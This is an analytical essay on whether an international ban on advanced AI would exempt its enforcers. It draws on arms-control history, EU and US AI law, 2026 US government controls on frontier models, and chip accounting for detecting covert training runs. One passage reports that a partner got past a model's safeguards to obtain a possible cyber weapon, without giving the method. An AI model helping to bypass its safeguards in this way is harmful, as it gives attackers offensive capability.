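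The NPT's members held a four-week review conference in spring 2026. It ended on 22 May without an agreed document, as the previous two had in 2015 and 2022. The immediate cause was a dispute over a sentence stating that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Diplomats told Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, that the United States insisted on criticism of Iran. Iran refused, and objected that the text no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on nuclear sites under IAEA safeguards. Many members thought Iran had broken its obligations. But the United States, one of the five exempt states, and Israel, a nuclear-armed country outside the treaty, had bombed a member without nuclear weapons, and the conference could not agree on any statement about the attacks.

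What happened to the rest of the draft is more relevant to an AI ban. The United States accused China of a secret nuclear test in 2020, and a Chinese official replied that Washington, with the largest nuclear arsenal, was trying to shift its responsibilities onto others. Flatoff and Kimball report that the five still worked together "methodically" to remove specific disarmament commitments. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists what the negotiators cut or weakened, including the urgency of disarmament, a successor to New START, and the principle that extending the treaty indefinitely did not entitle the five to keep their weapons indefinitely. The United States had also tried to delete a passage urging the nuclear powers to ratify the ban on nuclear tests, but other members saved it.

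Rivals can therefore cooperate to protect a privilege they share, even while accusing each other of cheating. That makes it more likely that the United States and China would use a two-member council, like the one in the MIRI agreement, to approve exceptions that favoured them both.

In November, Trump, Putin and Xi discussed nuclear weapons in Shenzhen. They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable and announced no arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The next review conference is due in 2031. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, has warned the five not to assume that others will keep their promises if the five ignore theirs. She may be right, but so far only North Korea has announced its withdrawal, and the five have faced only minor consequences for 56 years of slow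 progress.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

In 1968 five countries already had nuclear weapons that nobody could take from them by force, so the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) had to either allow those weapons or go ahead without those countries. No country yet has a superintelligence. A government that wanted a formal exemption from an early AI ban would have to ask for permission to build something new after arguing that it was too dangerous for anyone else to build, which is much harder to defend than keeping an existing arsenal. The NPT is therefore weak evidence that an early ban would openly exempt its enforcers, and much stronger evidence that a late ban would. If one country already had a superintelligence it could control, the others would face the same choice as the non-nuclear states in 1968, probably with less bargaining power.

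The difference is smaller for existing AI. The MIRI agreement would let its members keep running the models they already have, so what a country may keep would depend on what it had built by a certain date, as under Article IX(3) of the NPT. The MIRI rule is milder because nobody could add to the stock, whereas the NPT sets no limit on how many warheads the five may build. But a future deadline would encourage every laboratory to finish its largest training run during the negotiations. Negotiators could avoid this by choosing a date that had already passed, as the NPT's drafters did.

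Under an early ban, the United States and China would be more like Japan than like the nuclear powers of 1968. Japan has the reactors, engineers and separated plutonium to build nuclear weapons quite quickly, but it has promised not to, and IAEA inspectors check its nuclear material closely. So a very capable country can accept a prohibition without an exemption and keep to it for decades. Japan, however, has a powerful ally to protect it and does not run the system that inspects it. The United States and China would give up an advantage, have nobody stronger to protect them, and supply much of the intelligence used to catch cheats. The NPT exempted every state in that position, so it has never had to restrain one.

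The treaty has not produced a monopoly either. It left nuclear weapons with five governments that mostly feared one another, and each could expect retaliation if it used its arsenal to dominate the rest. The NPT therefore supports the earlier argument's premise that enforcers will be exempt, but not its premise that exemption leads to lasting dominance. An AI exemption shared by the United States and China would also begin without a monopoly, but one might emerge if either country gained a large enough lead to disarm the other.

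If governments exempt some states from an AI ban, perhaps for safety research, they could learn from how the NPT's non-nuclear members lost their leverage. In 1995, those members could threaten the five nuclear states' exemption only by threatening the whole treaty, which protected them more than it protected the five. An AI agreement could make the ban indefinite but have the exemption expire every few years unless a majority of the non-exempt members voted to renew it. The exempt states could still ignore a vote against them, but they would then be openly breaking the ban, and the other members could object without giving up their own protection.

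## Weapons bans that formally bound everyone

Four years after the nuclear treaty opened for signature, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which forbids every party, without exemption, to develop, produce or stockpile germs and toxins as weapons. Like the nuclear treaty, it grew out of identical American and Soviet drafts, which the two governments submitted in August 1971, according to the encyclopedia entry *Biological Weapons Convention*. It opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and came into force in March 1975. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union became its depositaries, the governments that keep the official text and record who has joined. By the time the Soviet Union signed, its leaders had ordered a new secret biological weapons programme, which became the largest in history.

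### The Soviet programme

President Richard Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in November 1969, and journalists watched the disposal of its stocks. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) explains why Moscow decided to do the opposite at about the same time. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo, argued that the Americans were likely to use genetic engineering to make deadlier germs. In 1971 a top-secret edict ordered the creation of Biopreparat, which would develop biological weapons under civilian cover.

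Biopreparat had about 40 research and production sites, and the whole Soviet programme employed between 25,000 and 32,000 people, according to the Federation of American Scientists' page *Biological Weapons*. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's first deputy chief from 1988 to 1992, writes in *Biohazard* that nearly every important government institution took part, including the health and agriculture ministries. Defectors later reported that Soviet researchers studied about 50 disease agents and made weapons from about a dozen. From 1984 their top priority was to make germs such as plague resistant to Western antibiotics, according to *Bioweapons from Russia* in *Issues in Science and Technology*.

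Biopreparat's cover story was partly true, since roughly half of its staff worked on cures and antidotes. The convention lets every party keep germs for protective and other peaceful purposes. It provides no inspectors, and even inspectors might have struggled to tell a vaccine laboratory from a weapons laboratory. An exemption for safety research in an AI ban could give cheaters similar cover.

Soviet officials classified their biological weapons programme more strictly than nuclear weapons because it was about to become illegal. Vladimir Pasechnik ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, but The Spectator (1993) reported that he learned its work broke a treaty only after he defected. Employees can expose a violation only if they know about it. Engineers on a covert AI project would probably know more than Pasechnik did, because a limit written in FLOP is public and they could easily compare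 it with their own work.

The programme came close to exposure in 1979, when anthrax killed at least 68 people in the city of Sverdlovsk, downwind of a military biological site. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and Moscow and Washington argued about the cause through the 1980s, according to the National Security Archive. American intelligence was too poor to settle the matter. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, whose book is summarised in FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, call the intelligence for the 1970s "meager and often of dubious value". When Pasechnik defected to Britain in October 1989, he described a programme ten times larger than American or British analysts had estimated.

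Exposure did not quickly end the cheating. Hoffman (2010), in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*, reconstructs the events from Kremlin papers. In January 1990 the Soviet foreign ministry proposed exchanging some information with the Americans, but backed down when the defence minister objected that this would contradict years of denials. The American and British ambassadors protested privately in May. The next day the Politburo member in charge of military industry sent President Mikhail Gorbachev a misleading account of the programme. In August the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, was still using talking points that included the line "We have no biological weapons". Western experts visited some sites in January 1991 and came away more suspicious. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, admitted the violation in 1992, but Russia now denies that an offensive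 programme ever existed.

Article VI of the convention allows any party to complain to the UN Security Council, so the United States could have done so, but the Soviet Union could have vetoed any investigation or punishment. Russia was the first government to use Article VI, in 2022, when it accused the United States of military biological work in Ukraine. Only Russia and China voted for an investigation, while the United States, Britain and France voted against it. The vote was a poor test of the procedure because Russia had produced little evidence, but the United States could also have vetoed an investigation backed by strong evidence. In 1990 the Western governments were also negotiating with Gorbachev on other matters, including the future of Germany, which probably made them less willing to accuse him in public.

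Biopreparat is strong evidence for one part of the monopoly argument, that a great power can hide a very large violation for years. It is weaker evidence that other states' compliance tempts a government to cheat, because many Soviet officials did not believe the Americans were complying. The Soviet health minister toured former American weapons laboratories in 1972 and complained that the visit was superficial. The KGB told Biopreparat's scientists that the American programme continued. Washington had encouraged this belief with a deception campaign in the late 1960s that falsely hinted at a secret programme, which Leitenberg and Zilinskas call "a horrendous mistake". The Soviet Union also did not gain dominance, because it could not threaten anyone with weapons it denied having, and it already had nuclear ones. By contrast, a state might use a secret superintelligence without admitting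 it had one.

### Inspections a president may refuse

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since April 1997, also binds every party equally, but it has inspectors. Parties declare their stocks and plants to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which inspects them. A party that suspects another of cheating can request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. In *Chemical Weapons Convention*, a briefing for the US Congress, Bowman (2002) called these checks the most extensive and intrusive in any arms control treaty.

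Congress then weakened the inspection rules for the United States. Under a 1998 law, now in Title 22 of the U.S. Code, the president may refuse an inspection of any American facility if he determines it may threaten national security interests. To carry out a challenge inspection without consent, the government must get a criminal search warrant from a judge, which requires evidence of a probable violation. The U.S. Code also bars inspectors from sending samples to laboratories outside the country, which therefore can't check disputed results.

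The warrant rule is fairly easy to defend, since the US constitution protects private owners from unreasonable searches. The president's right of refusal is harder to justify because it also covers the government's own sites, where a state programme would most likely be. The convention contains no such right, and critics told Congress that using it could put the United States in breach. They also said other countries might copy the right even if no president ever used it. No country requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so no president had to decide whether to refuse one.

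American politicians added these exceptions at home, after negotiators had finished the text. The Senate approved the convention 74 to 26 with 28 agreed conditions, including the rule on samples. An AI ban that reached the Senate would probably attract similar conditions, and other parties would then have to accept them or lose the country with the most advanced AI companies as a member.

The United States also pressured the inspectors' leadership. In April 2002 it led a successful campaign to remove José Bustani, the OPCW's director-general, accusing him of mismanagement and disdain for the executive council. Member states voted 48 to 7 to remove him, with 43 abstentions. Bustani said the United States wanted him out because he was trying to bring Iraq into the convention, which might have complicated the case for war. The following year an international labour tribunal ruled his dismissal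 unlawful. The United States needed other countries' votes to remove him, so it did not control the organisation outright, but later directors had good reason to avoid offending the United States.

Unlike the nuclear treaty, the convention nevertheless got the two largest holders to destroy their declared stocks while inspectors watched. Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in 2023. PolicyRisk, an online guide to American law, lists plants in Kentucky and Colorado as the last American sites. Both countries missed even the extended deadline of 2012, and neither suffered a serious penalty. In 2002 the Pentagon raised its estimate of the cost of destruction from $13.2 billion to $23.7 billion.

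This is good evidence that great powers will sometimes carry out an equal ban at considerable cost, though they were giving up weapons they no longer valued much. Zilinskas quotes a Soviet general as saying that chemical weapons had lost their significance once armies had nuclear ones. Inspectors could also confirm only that each country had destroyed what it had declared. By 2002, American officials suspected that Russia's declarations left out new types of chemical agent. In 2018, a few months after Russia finished destroying its declared stock, someone poisoned the former spy Sergei Skripal in England with Novichok, a nerve agent from a Soviet programme. Britain blamed the Russian state, which denied responsibility.

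### The UN inspectors in Iraq

A powerful state can also use inspectors to gather intelligence for itself. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to find and eliminate Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. This was not an equal ban, since the Council had imposed it on a defeated country, but UNSCOM depended on its members much as an AI ban authority might. Rolf Ekeus, its first head, said in Arms Control Today's *Shifting Priorities* (2000) that governments lent UNSCOM many of its staff because the Council wanted good inspectors without a permanent bureaucracy.

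By 1996 inspectors were eavesdropping on the Iraqi units that hid the weapons. The United States supplied equipment, and British and Israeli analysts helped interpret the recordings. The same units guarded Saddam Hussein, so the recordings also contained information about his security. Scott Ritter, who led the inspectors' work on concealment, said his team threw that material away. He told Lynch (1999), in *US Used UN to Spy on Iraq, Aides Say*, that American agencies took over the eavesdropping in spring 1998 and had not briefed UNSCOM once by August, when he resigned. Richard Butler, who had succeeded Ekeus, denied handing anything over.

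American officials told TIME that the new devices had picked up details of possible bombing targets, but that this information was only moderately helpful. In December 1998 the United States and Britain bombed Iraq, hitting some of the security organisations that UNSCOM had been investigating. Lynch could not establish whether the recordings had helped to choose the targets. *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* (Lippman and Goshko, 1999) also quotes officials as saying that any intelligence was a by-product of the search for weapons. That is a reasonable defence of the original eavesdropping, because inspectors could hardly study the people hiding the weapons without learning about the president they guarded.

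It does not cover a second operation, which the Washington Post uncovered in March 1999. In 1996, American technicians had installed a system to send pictures from UNSCOM's cameras to its Baghdad headquarters, and had hidden antennas in it to intercept messages between Iraqi commanders. Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* reports that, according to the Post's sources, the operation was unrelated to banned weapons and UNSCOM did not know about it. In CBS News's *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*, a White House spokesman said that everything the United States did was meant to support UNSCOM. Ekeus later disagreed, saying in The Irish Times' *America ‘exploited’ UN Iraq arms inspectors* that the Americans had tried to steer inspections towards their own interests, including Iraq's conventional forces and Saddam's whereabouts.

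The inspectors had left Iraq just before the bombing, and Iraq did not let any back in until late 2002. Iraq had obstructed inspections long before the spying became public, but the revelations made UNSCOM harder to defend, and the Security Council replaced it in December 1999. A UN panel had recommended that inspectors be UN employees wherever possible. An AI ban authority would find this difficult at first, because many of the people who can recognise a forbidden training run work for American or Chinese companies. If the American and Chinese governments supplied the inspectors, other countries' secrets could reach a covert project, which is the kind of leak Carlsmith expects governments to fear.

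### Missiles, lasers and landmines

The United States and the Soviet Union did better when they inspected each other. In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, they gave up all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 missiles, more than two-thirds of them Soviet. Each sent its own inspectors to the other's sites, with no central authority between them. Ritter told the Yale Oral History program that he worked on these inspections in the Soviet Union before he joined UNSCOM.

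The inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty had specified. The United States later concluded that Russia had secretly begun developing a banned cruise missile by the mid-2000s. It made the accusation public in 2014, failed to change Russia's behaviour and withdrew in 2019. Russia denied cheating and accused the United States of violating the treaty. The timing suggests that inspections had helped keep both sides compliant, but China, which had never joined the treaty, had also built a large force of the kind of missiles it banned, and this gave both Russia and the United States a reason to leave.

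The protocol on blinding laser weapons, which MIRI cites as a precedent for an AI ban, has a cleaner record. Governments adopted it in 1995, before any army depended on such weapons, although a Chinese company was already marketing one. All five permanent members of the Security Council have joined, and no army seems to have adopted the weapon since. The protocol has no inspectors, so it probably succeeded because governments hardly wanted what they gave up. It still allows armies to use lasers to guide bombs, damage sensors or dazzle people temporarily. An early AI ban would also prohibit something that nobody yet has, but the leading powers want advanced AI far more than they wanted blinding lasers.

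Landmines were different because armies were using them. During the final negotiations on the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines, the United States asked for an exception for the Korean peninsula, where it considered mines essential to South Korea's defence. The other negotiators refused, and the United States stayed out. Russia and China did not join either. More than 160 countries did, and they have destroyed tens of millions of mines. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland withdrew because they felt threatened after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and by February 2026 all five withdrawals had taken effect.

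The negotiators got a mine treaty without exemptions, but it did not bind the countries with the largest armed forces. The treaty was still worthwhile because each country that gives up mines spares civilians on its own territory. A similar AI ban would be much less useful. If the United States and China stayed outside, their laboratories could continue developing AI while everyone else stopped, and the ban would help create the monopoly its members feared.

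### Exemptions, violations and refusals

The table compares these bans by how the Security Council's five permanent members behaved, since those states most resemble the likely enforcers of an AI ban.

| Ban | Formal exemption | Secret violation | Refusal to join |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | None | Soviet Union, admitted in 1992 | None today |
| Chemical weapons | None | Russia, according to Britain and others | None |
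| INF missiles | None | Russia, according to the United States | Only two countries negotiated it |
| Blinding lasers | None | None known | None |
| Landmines | None | None known among those that joined | United States, Russia and China |

The table includes only bans with equal terms, so its lack of formal exemptions doesn't show how often governments demand them. The nuclear treaty would add five countries to that column. The table also omits the American right to refuse chemical inspections, a practical exemption that could conceal a violation but doesn't prove that one occurred.

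Moscow admitted to one violation and denied the other two. If we count only the admitted case, one violation in five bans is compatible with a true violation rate anywhere from below 1% to about 70%, at the 95% confidence level, even if we treat the bans as a random sample. They are not a random sample, and well-known cases may make cheating look more common than it is. Historians write long books about Biopreparat, while few people study the 1971 treaty that keeps nuclear weapons off the seabed, which no party seems to have broken.

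Undetected cheating has the opposite effect. In September 1989, 17 years after the Soviet Union signed the biological weapons ban, the same table would have listed only a disputed anthrax outbreak as evidence of Soviet cheating. If the chance of exposing a violation is 50%, there is on average one hidden violation for every known one, but nobody knows the real chance, and it probably varies a great deal between bans. An army has to test-fly a missile before relying on it, and satellites and radar can detect those tests, whereas a germ laboratory can do most of its work indoors.

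There are few cases to judge from, but a weapon's usefulness seems to explain whether the great powers gave it up better than the equality of the terms does. They gave up blinding lasers and ageing chemical stocks with little resistance, but several kept landmines, and Moscow secretly kept biological weapons it thought it needed. Washington and Moscow gave up useful missiles under the INF Treaty, when each could send its own inspectors to the other. Washington and Beijing both regard advanced AI as useful, so equal terms alone would probably not restrain them.

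## Exemptions for states in current AI law

Governments usually exempt their own armed forces and intelligence services from their AI rules, and they do so openly. The two clearest examples are European. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems that companies sell or organisations use in the EU's 27 member countries. The Council of Europe, a separate human rights organisation with 46 members, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024, and the United States was among the first to sign.

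### The European exclusions

The AI Act's exclusion is in Article 2(3), which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces on its website. The exclusion in the Council of Europe's convention (2024) is in Article 3.

| | AI Act | Council of Europe convention |
|---|---|---|
| National security | Does not apply to AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes" | A party "shall not be required to apply this Convention" to activities that protect its national security interests |
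| Defence | Same exclusion | "Matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope of this Convention" |
| Condition | The purpose must be exclusive | National-security activities must respect international law and democratic institutions |
| Private contractors | Outside the Act too, "regardless of the type of entity carrying out those activities" | Outside if the activity protects national security |
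| Research before release | Outside the Act | Outside, unless tests could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law |

The AI Act's exclusion depends on what a system is used for, regardless of who owns it. If a company builds a targeting system only for the French army, both the company and the army are exempt. If the company sells the same system to the police, the Act applies to that use. EU Monitor, which tracks EU legislation, notes that the exclusion also covers the output of AI systems, so an intelligence service can use results from a system abroad without bringing that system under the Act.

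The Act bans a few uses of AI, but Article 2(3) exempts national-security work from those bans too. The ban on live facial recognition by police in public places also has its own exceptions, which let officers use it to look for a missing person or prevent a terrorist attack, for example. These exceptions form a small, formal enforcer exemption, probably the closest thing in current AI law to the one that critics of an AI ban expect.

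The Act's exemption for training applies to everyone, not just states. According to the European Commission, the Act does not cover research and development before a system or model reaches the market. A defence ministry or a company could therefore train a very large model and store it unused without breaking the Act.

The EU's reasons mainly concern who has the power to legislate. The Act's own explanation, *Recital 24* (copied on artificialintelligenceact.eu), cites the EU treaty, which leaves national security to each member country, and describes public international law as the better framework for military AI. The Council of Europe had even less choice, because its 1949 founding statute puts defence outside its remit. Both organisations would probably have excluded armies from a law on almost any subject, so the defence exclusions reveal little about AI.

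The AI convention's national-security clause is better evidence, because the Council of Europe's main treaty, the European Convention on Human Rights, has no such blanket exclusion. It lets governments restrict some rights to protect national security, but they may have to justify the restriction in court. CINGO's *Limitations Related To National Security In CoE Framework Convention on AI* (2023), a position paper from the Council of Europe's conference of non-governmental organisations, takes that treaty as its starting point. The negotiators still kept a broad exclusion, which SecurityWeek's *The AI Convention* describes as one of the compromises "necessary to satisfy multiple nations". That explanation is plausible, and it is discouraging for anyone who hopes to get many governments to sign a strict ban.

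*The AI Act National Security Exception*, published on *Verfassungsblog*, a forum for constitutional lawyers, argues that the exclusion contradicts earlier EU case law. In 2020, for instance, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that EU privacy law still applied when governments made telephone and internet companies hand over data for national security. The essay also questions whether anyone can reliably separate national security from public security, which the Act does cover. A system that monitors a violent protest movement could serve either purpose, and the government running it has a motive to classify it as national security to avoid the Act's rules. Statewatch, a civil liberties group, worries more about the police, and warns that AI could give discriminatory policing "a veneer of technical objectivity and fairness".

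The labelling problem would be worse under an AI ban. If a ban used the wording of the Council of Europe's convention, each government could declare that its largest data centre protected its national security interests, and inspectors would have no right to enter.

### State laws that regulate companies

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, regulate the developers of the largest models. Both require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework. New York requires only developers above that threshold to report serious incidents, while California requires every developer of a frontier model to do so. A government laboratory earns no revenue in the sense these laws use, so none of these duties apply to it except California's incident reporting.

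California's reporting duty could not bind a federal laboratory either. The US Supreme Court has long held that a state may not regulate the federal government's operations without Congress's permission. SB 53 also excludes the federal government's lawful activity from its definition of catastrophic risk. A company that trained a model for the Pentagon would still have to obey the law, but it could redact parts of its published documents to protect national security.

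Neither state limits how large a model anyone may train. China's 2023 rules on generative AI have a similar gap because they cover only services offered to the public, not models that a ministry or the army keeps for itself.

### Washington as gatekeeper

Congress has passed no comparable federal law, but during 2026 the Trump administration gained considerable control over who could use the strongest American models. The first step was Executive Order 14409 of 2 June (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the main American signals intelligence service, uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models are "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted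 partners", whom they choose together with the government. The arrangement is voluntary, and section 3(c) rules out using the order as authority for a mandatory licence.

The official reason for early access is defence against hackers. A government can sensibly use the 30 days to look for the weaknesses a model would expose and repair its own networks first. The same access also lets intelligence agencies study a new offensive tool before anyone except its developer. Section 3 requires protections for developers' confidential information and intellectual property, but it does not limit the agencies to defensive tests.

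Three days later, Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It directs security agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff "without delay" and to close the gap between what they and the public can use. Agencies may develop their own AI where commercial products do not suit them, and officials must plan new high-security computing facilities. A classified annex was due within 90 days. The American privacy group EPIC objected in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum only "pays lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy law.

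The government soon restricted one of Anthropic's models without a licensing law. Anthropic had released the model in two versions on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was for selected organisations that defend computer networks. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either version, wherever they lived and even if they worked for the company. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both versions for everyone.

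In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026), a law professor at the University of Minnesota, says this was the first time the government had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. He thinks the department probably relied on rules under which showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as exporting it. Officials can impose such a restriction by letter, without public consultation. He finds the legal theory plausible but doubts that using a model over the internet counts as an export. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog also treats the regulations as a strained fit.

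Sacks, the former Trump official, said that a trusted partner had got past Fable's safeguards, that the result could work as a cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the technique had exposed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find. It later reported that every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could reproduce the most serious result. These findings make the order look excessive, but they come from Anthropic, which has the most to gain from that conclusion.

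Anthropic added a filter that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June. Both models returned the next day, although Mythos 5 was at first available only to some American organisations. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that officials had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026). He might have meant only security, but foreign customers could reasonably take the word more broadly.

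While those controls were still in place, the White House asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first such request before a launch. OpenAI gave a small group of partners access on 26 June, and The Decoder reported that its chief executive told staff the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis". OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* said the company did not want this to become the "long-term default". The general release followed on 9 July. A source told Axios that the administration had given a "green light", but a White House official responded that "No such permission is required or granted" (Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026)).

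Critics doubt that any of this is voluntary. Adam Conner argues in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that companies comply because they saw what happened to Anthropic. He accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, but wants Congress to require disclosure and give companies access to the courts. He describes a hypothetical administration that uses secret rules to give one political party early access before an election and deny it to the other. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the other side of American politics, reaches much the same conclusion about licensing in *What Should Be Done* (2026).

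The administration finished its framework in early August but did not publish it. Two months later, Conner (2026) found in *The Many Open Questions*, published in the legal publication *Lawfare*, that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered, who had access or whether companies could share their models with foreign governments. The last question could matter a great deal to a future ban, because if an American company needed Washington's consent before foreign inspectors could test its models, the American government would control what the ban authority could learn about them.

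### How far the government exempted itself

In February 2026 the Pentagon moved to cut off Anthropic and make its own suppliers do the same. By April the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, was using Anthropic's Mythos model anyway, while government lawyers argued in court that the company's tools threatened national security (Axios' *Scoop: NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026)). The NSA was exempt in practice, and it evidently thought the model too useful to give up over a rule meant for others.

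Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) reports that some NSA analysts lost access to the new model after the June order, although the agency may have kept earlier versions under separate arrangements. The order formally restricted only foreigners, but American agencies lost access because a private company controlled the model and could not easily keep it running for them alone. A government that depends on companies for its AI may therefore find it hard to exempt itself from a sudden shutdown. Having its own models and data centres would avoid this difficulty, and NSPM-11 encourages agencies to build both.

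The arrangement is a small step towards monopoly. Thirty days is short compared with the 6 to 12 month lead that Amodei thinks American companies have over Chinese ones. The government did not stop anyone from training a more capable model or take ownership of the models it inspected. But it did gain regular early knowledge of what the leading companies can build, which would help it choose what to copy if a ban later closed those companies' projects.

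### From product rules to a ban

The European and American measures regulate products, mostly by setting who may sell, use or see them and on what terms. A military exclusion weakens such laws fairly little. The AI Act can still protect a job applicant from a biased screening program even though the French army is exempt. An AI ban with the same exclusion would fail at its main purpose, because a superintelligence in a military laboratory would be at least as dangerous as one in a company's. The conventions on chemical and biological weapons bind armed forces because they were written to restrain them.

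The negotiators of a ban would also have different interests from EU governments, which mostly trust each other's armies. Few EU governments would gain by putting a neighbour's intelligence service under the AI Act. The United States and China would worry most about each other's secret military projects, so each would have a strong reason to reject an exclusion that protected the other's. They might still agree to one if both valued their own freedom more than a check on the other, as the nuclear powers have protected their shared privilege under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Because security exclusions are already customary, defence ministries would probably ask for one in a ban, but their rivals might not agree.

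NSPM-11 requires agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can disable an AI system on which the armed forces depend. Plan A and the Multi-Sovereign strategy would conflict with this requirement, because letting other states destroy or switch off data centres would give them some power to disable such systems. Governments could try to resolve the conflict by keeping military systems on separate, smaller clusters outside their rivals' reach, but inspectors would then need some way to confirm that nobody was using those clusters for forbidden training.

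The memorandum replaced one from the Biden administration, and the next president could replace it just as easily. While it is in force, American negotiators would enter talks on a ban with instructions to secure "a decisive and enduring AI advantage against any and all adversaries".

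## Whether a state could train advanced AI in secret

A government that wanted to build advanced AI during a ban would need chips, electricity and staff, and its rivals would be looking for all three. A small project needs less of each and is harder to find, but it takes longer. Whether a state could succeed in secret therefore depends heavily on how small a useful project can be.

### Size, time and power

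Suppose a state has 100,000 H100 chips at a secret site. At the 40% efficiency assumed earlier, they perform

100,000 × (4 × 10^14) = 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second.

They would reach 10^24 FLOP, the limit in the MIRI agreement, in about 7 hours, and 10^26 FLOP in 29 days. The site would draw about 130 megawatts, roughly as much as 100,000 American homes. Estimates depend on which equipment is counted. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) gives about 70 megawatts for the chips alone and 150 with servers and network equipment included.

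*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how small a data centre must be to escape detection by outsiders. The last column below simplifies its findings.

| Chips | Power | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP | Could outsiders find it if nobody hid it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 130 MW | 7 hours | 29 days | Yes |
| 10,000 | 13 MW | 3 days | 9.5 months | Mostly |
| 1,000 | 1.3 MW | 29 days | 8 years | Much harder |
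| 100 | 0.13 MW | 9.5 months | 79 years | Hardly ever |

These times cover only the final training run. Developers also use a lot of compute on experiments beforehand, and they need chips to run the finished model. Nobody knows how much compute a superintelligence would take, so 10^26 FLOP is only an illustration.

A large cluster could exceed the MIRI limit in an afternoon and evening. Monthly inspections could easily miss that, so declared sites need continuous monitoring. Koopmanschap and Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, think this is achievable for chips that inspectors already know about, because inspectors can insist on shutting the site down as a last resort. Both expect the search for unknown chips to fail first.

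### Counting the chips

Investigators would start with chip accounting, comparing the number of chips made with the number whose owners they can name. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China without naming the owners. The remaining 3.36 million belong to small known companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of this remainder, which would leave on the order of a million chips unaccounted for.

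A million chips would fill ten clusters like the one in the example, but it is very unlikely that one cheat has them all, so the figure is best treated as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. Knowing who owns a chip also does not reveal where it is. Epoch AI has located data centres that hold about 15% of the world's chips, but it looked only for large ones that it could confirm from public sources. A ban authority that could demand companies' records would locate many more chips, provided the records had not been falsified.

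Smuggling can make the accounts badly wrong. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates, with 90% confidence, that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's compute. Epoch AI used two methods. One started with the nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents that prosecutors and journalists say went missing outside China, then adjusted for false allegations and undiscovered cases. The other multiplied the number of dealers in China's grey market by the amount each seemed to sell.

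The biggest unknown is the share of smuggling that is detected, which Epoch AI puts between 10% and 80%. If all of the 300,000 chips had reached China, the total would range from 375,000 at an 80% detection rate to 3 million at 10%. Some of the smuggled chips are probably among those that Epoch AI could not trace to an owner, so adding the two estimates would count those chips twice.

American export controls evidently failed to stop a very large illegal trade. But the United States had no help from China, where reselling the chips is legal. If China had signed a ban, its police would be expected to join the search. That would help a great deal in catching a rogue company, but very little if the Chinese government itself were breaking the ban. Records can also expose small purchases. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit trade, used Chinese government documents to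 find universities and research institutes that had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips. Those buyers had left a public paper trail, which a secret military project would presumably avoid.

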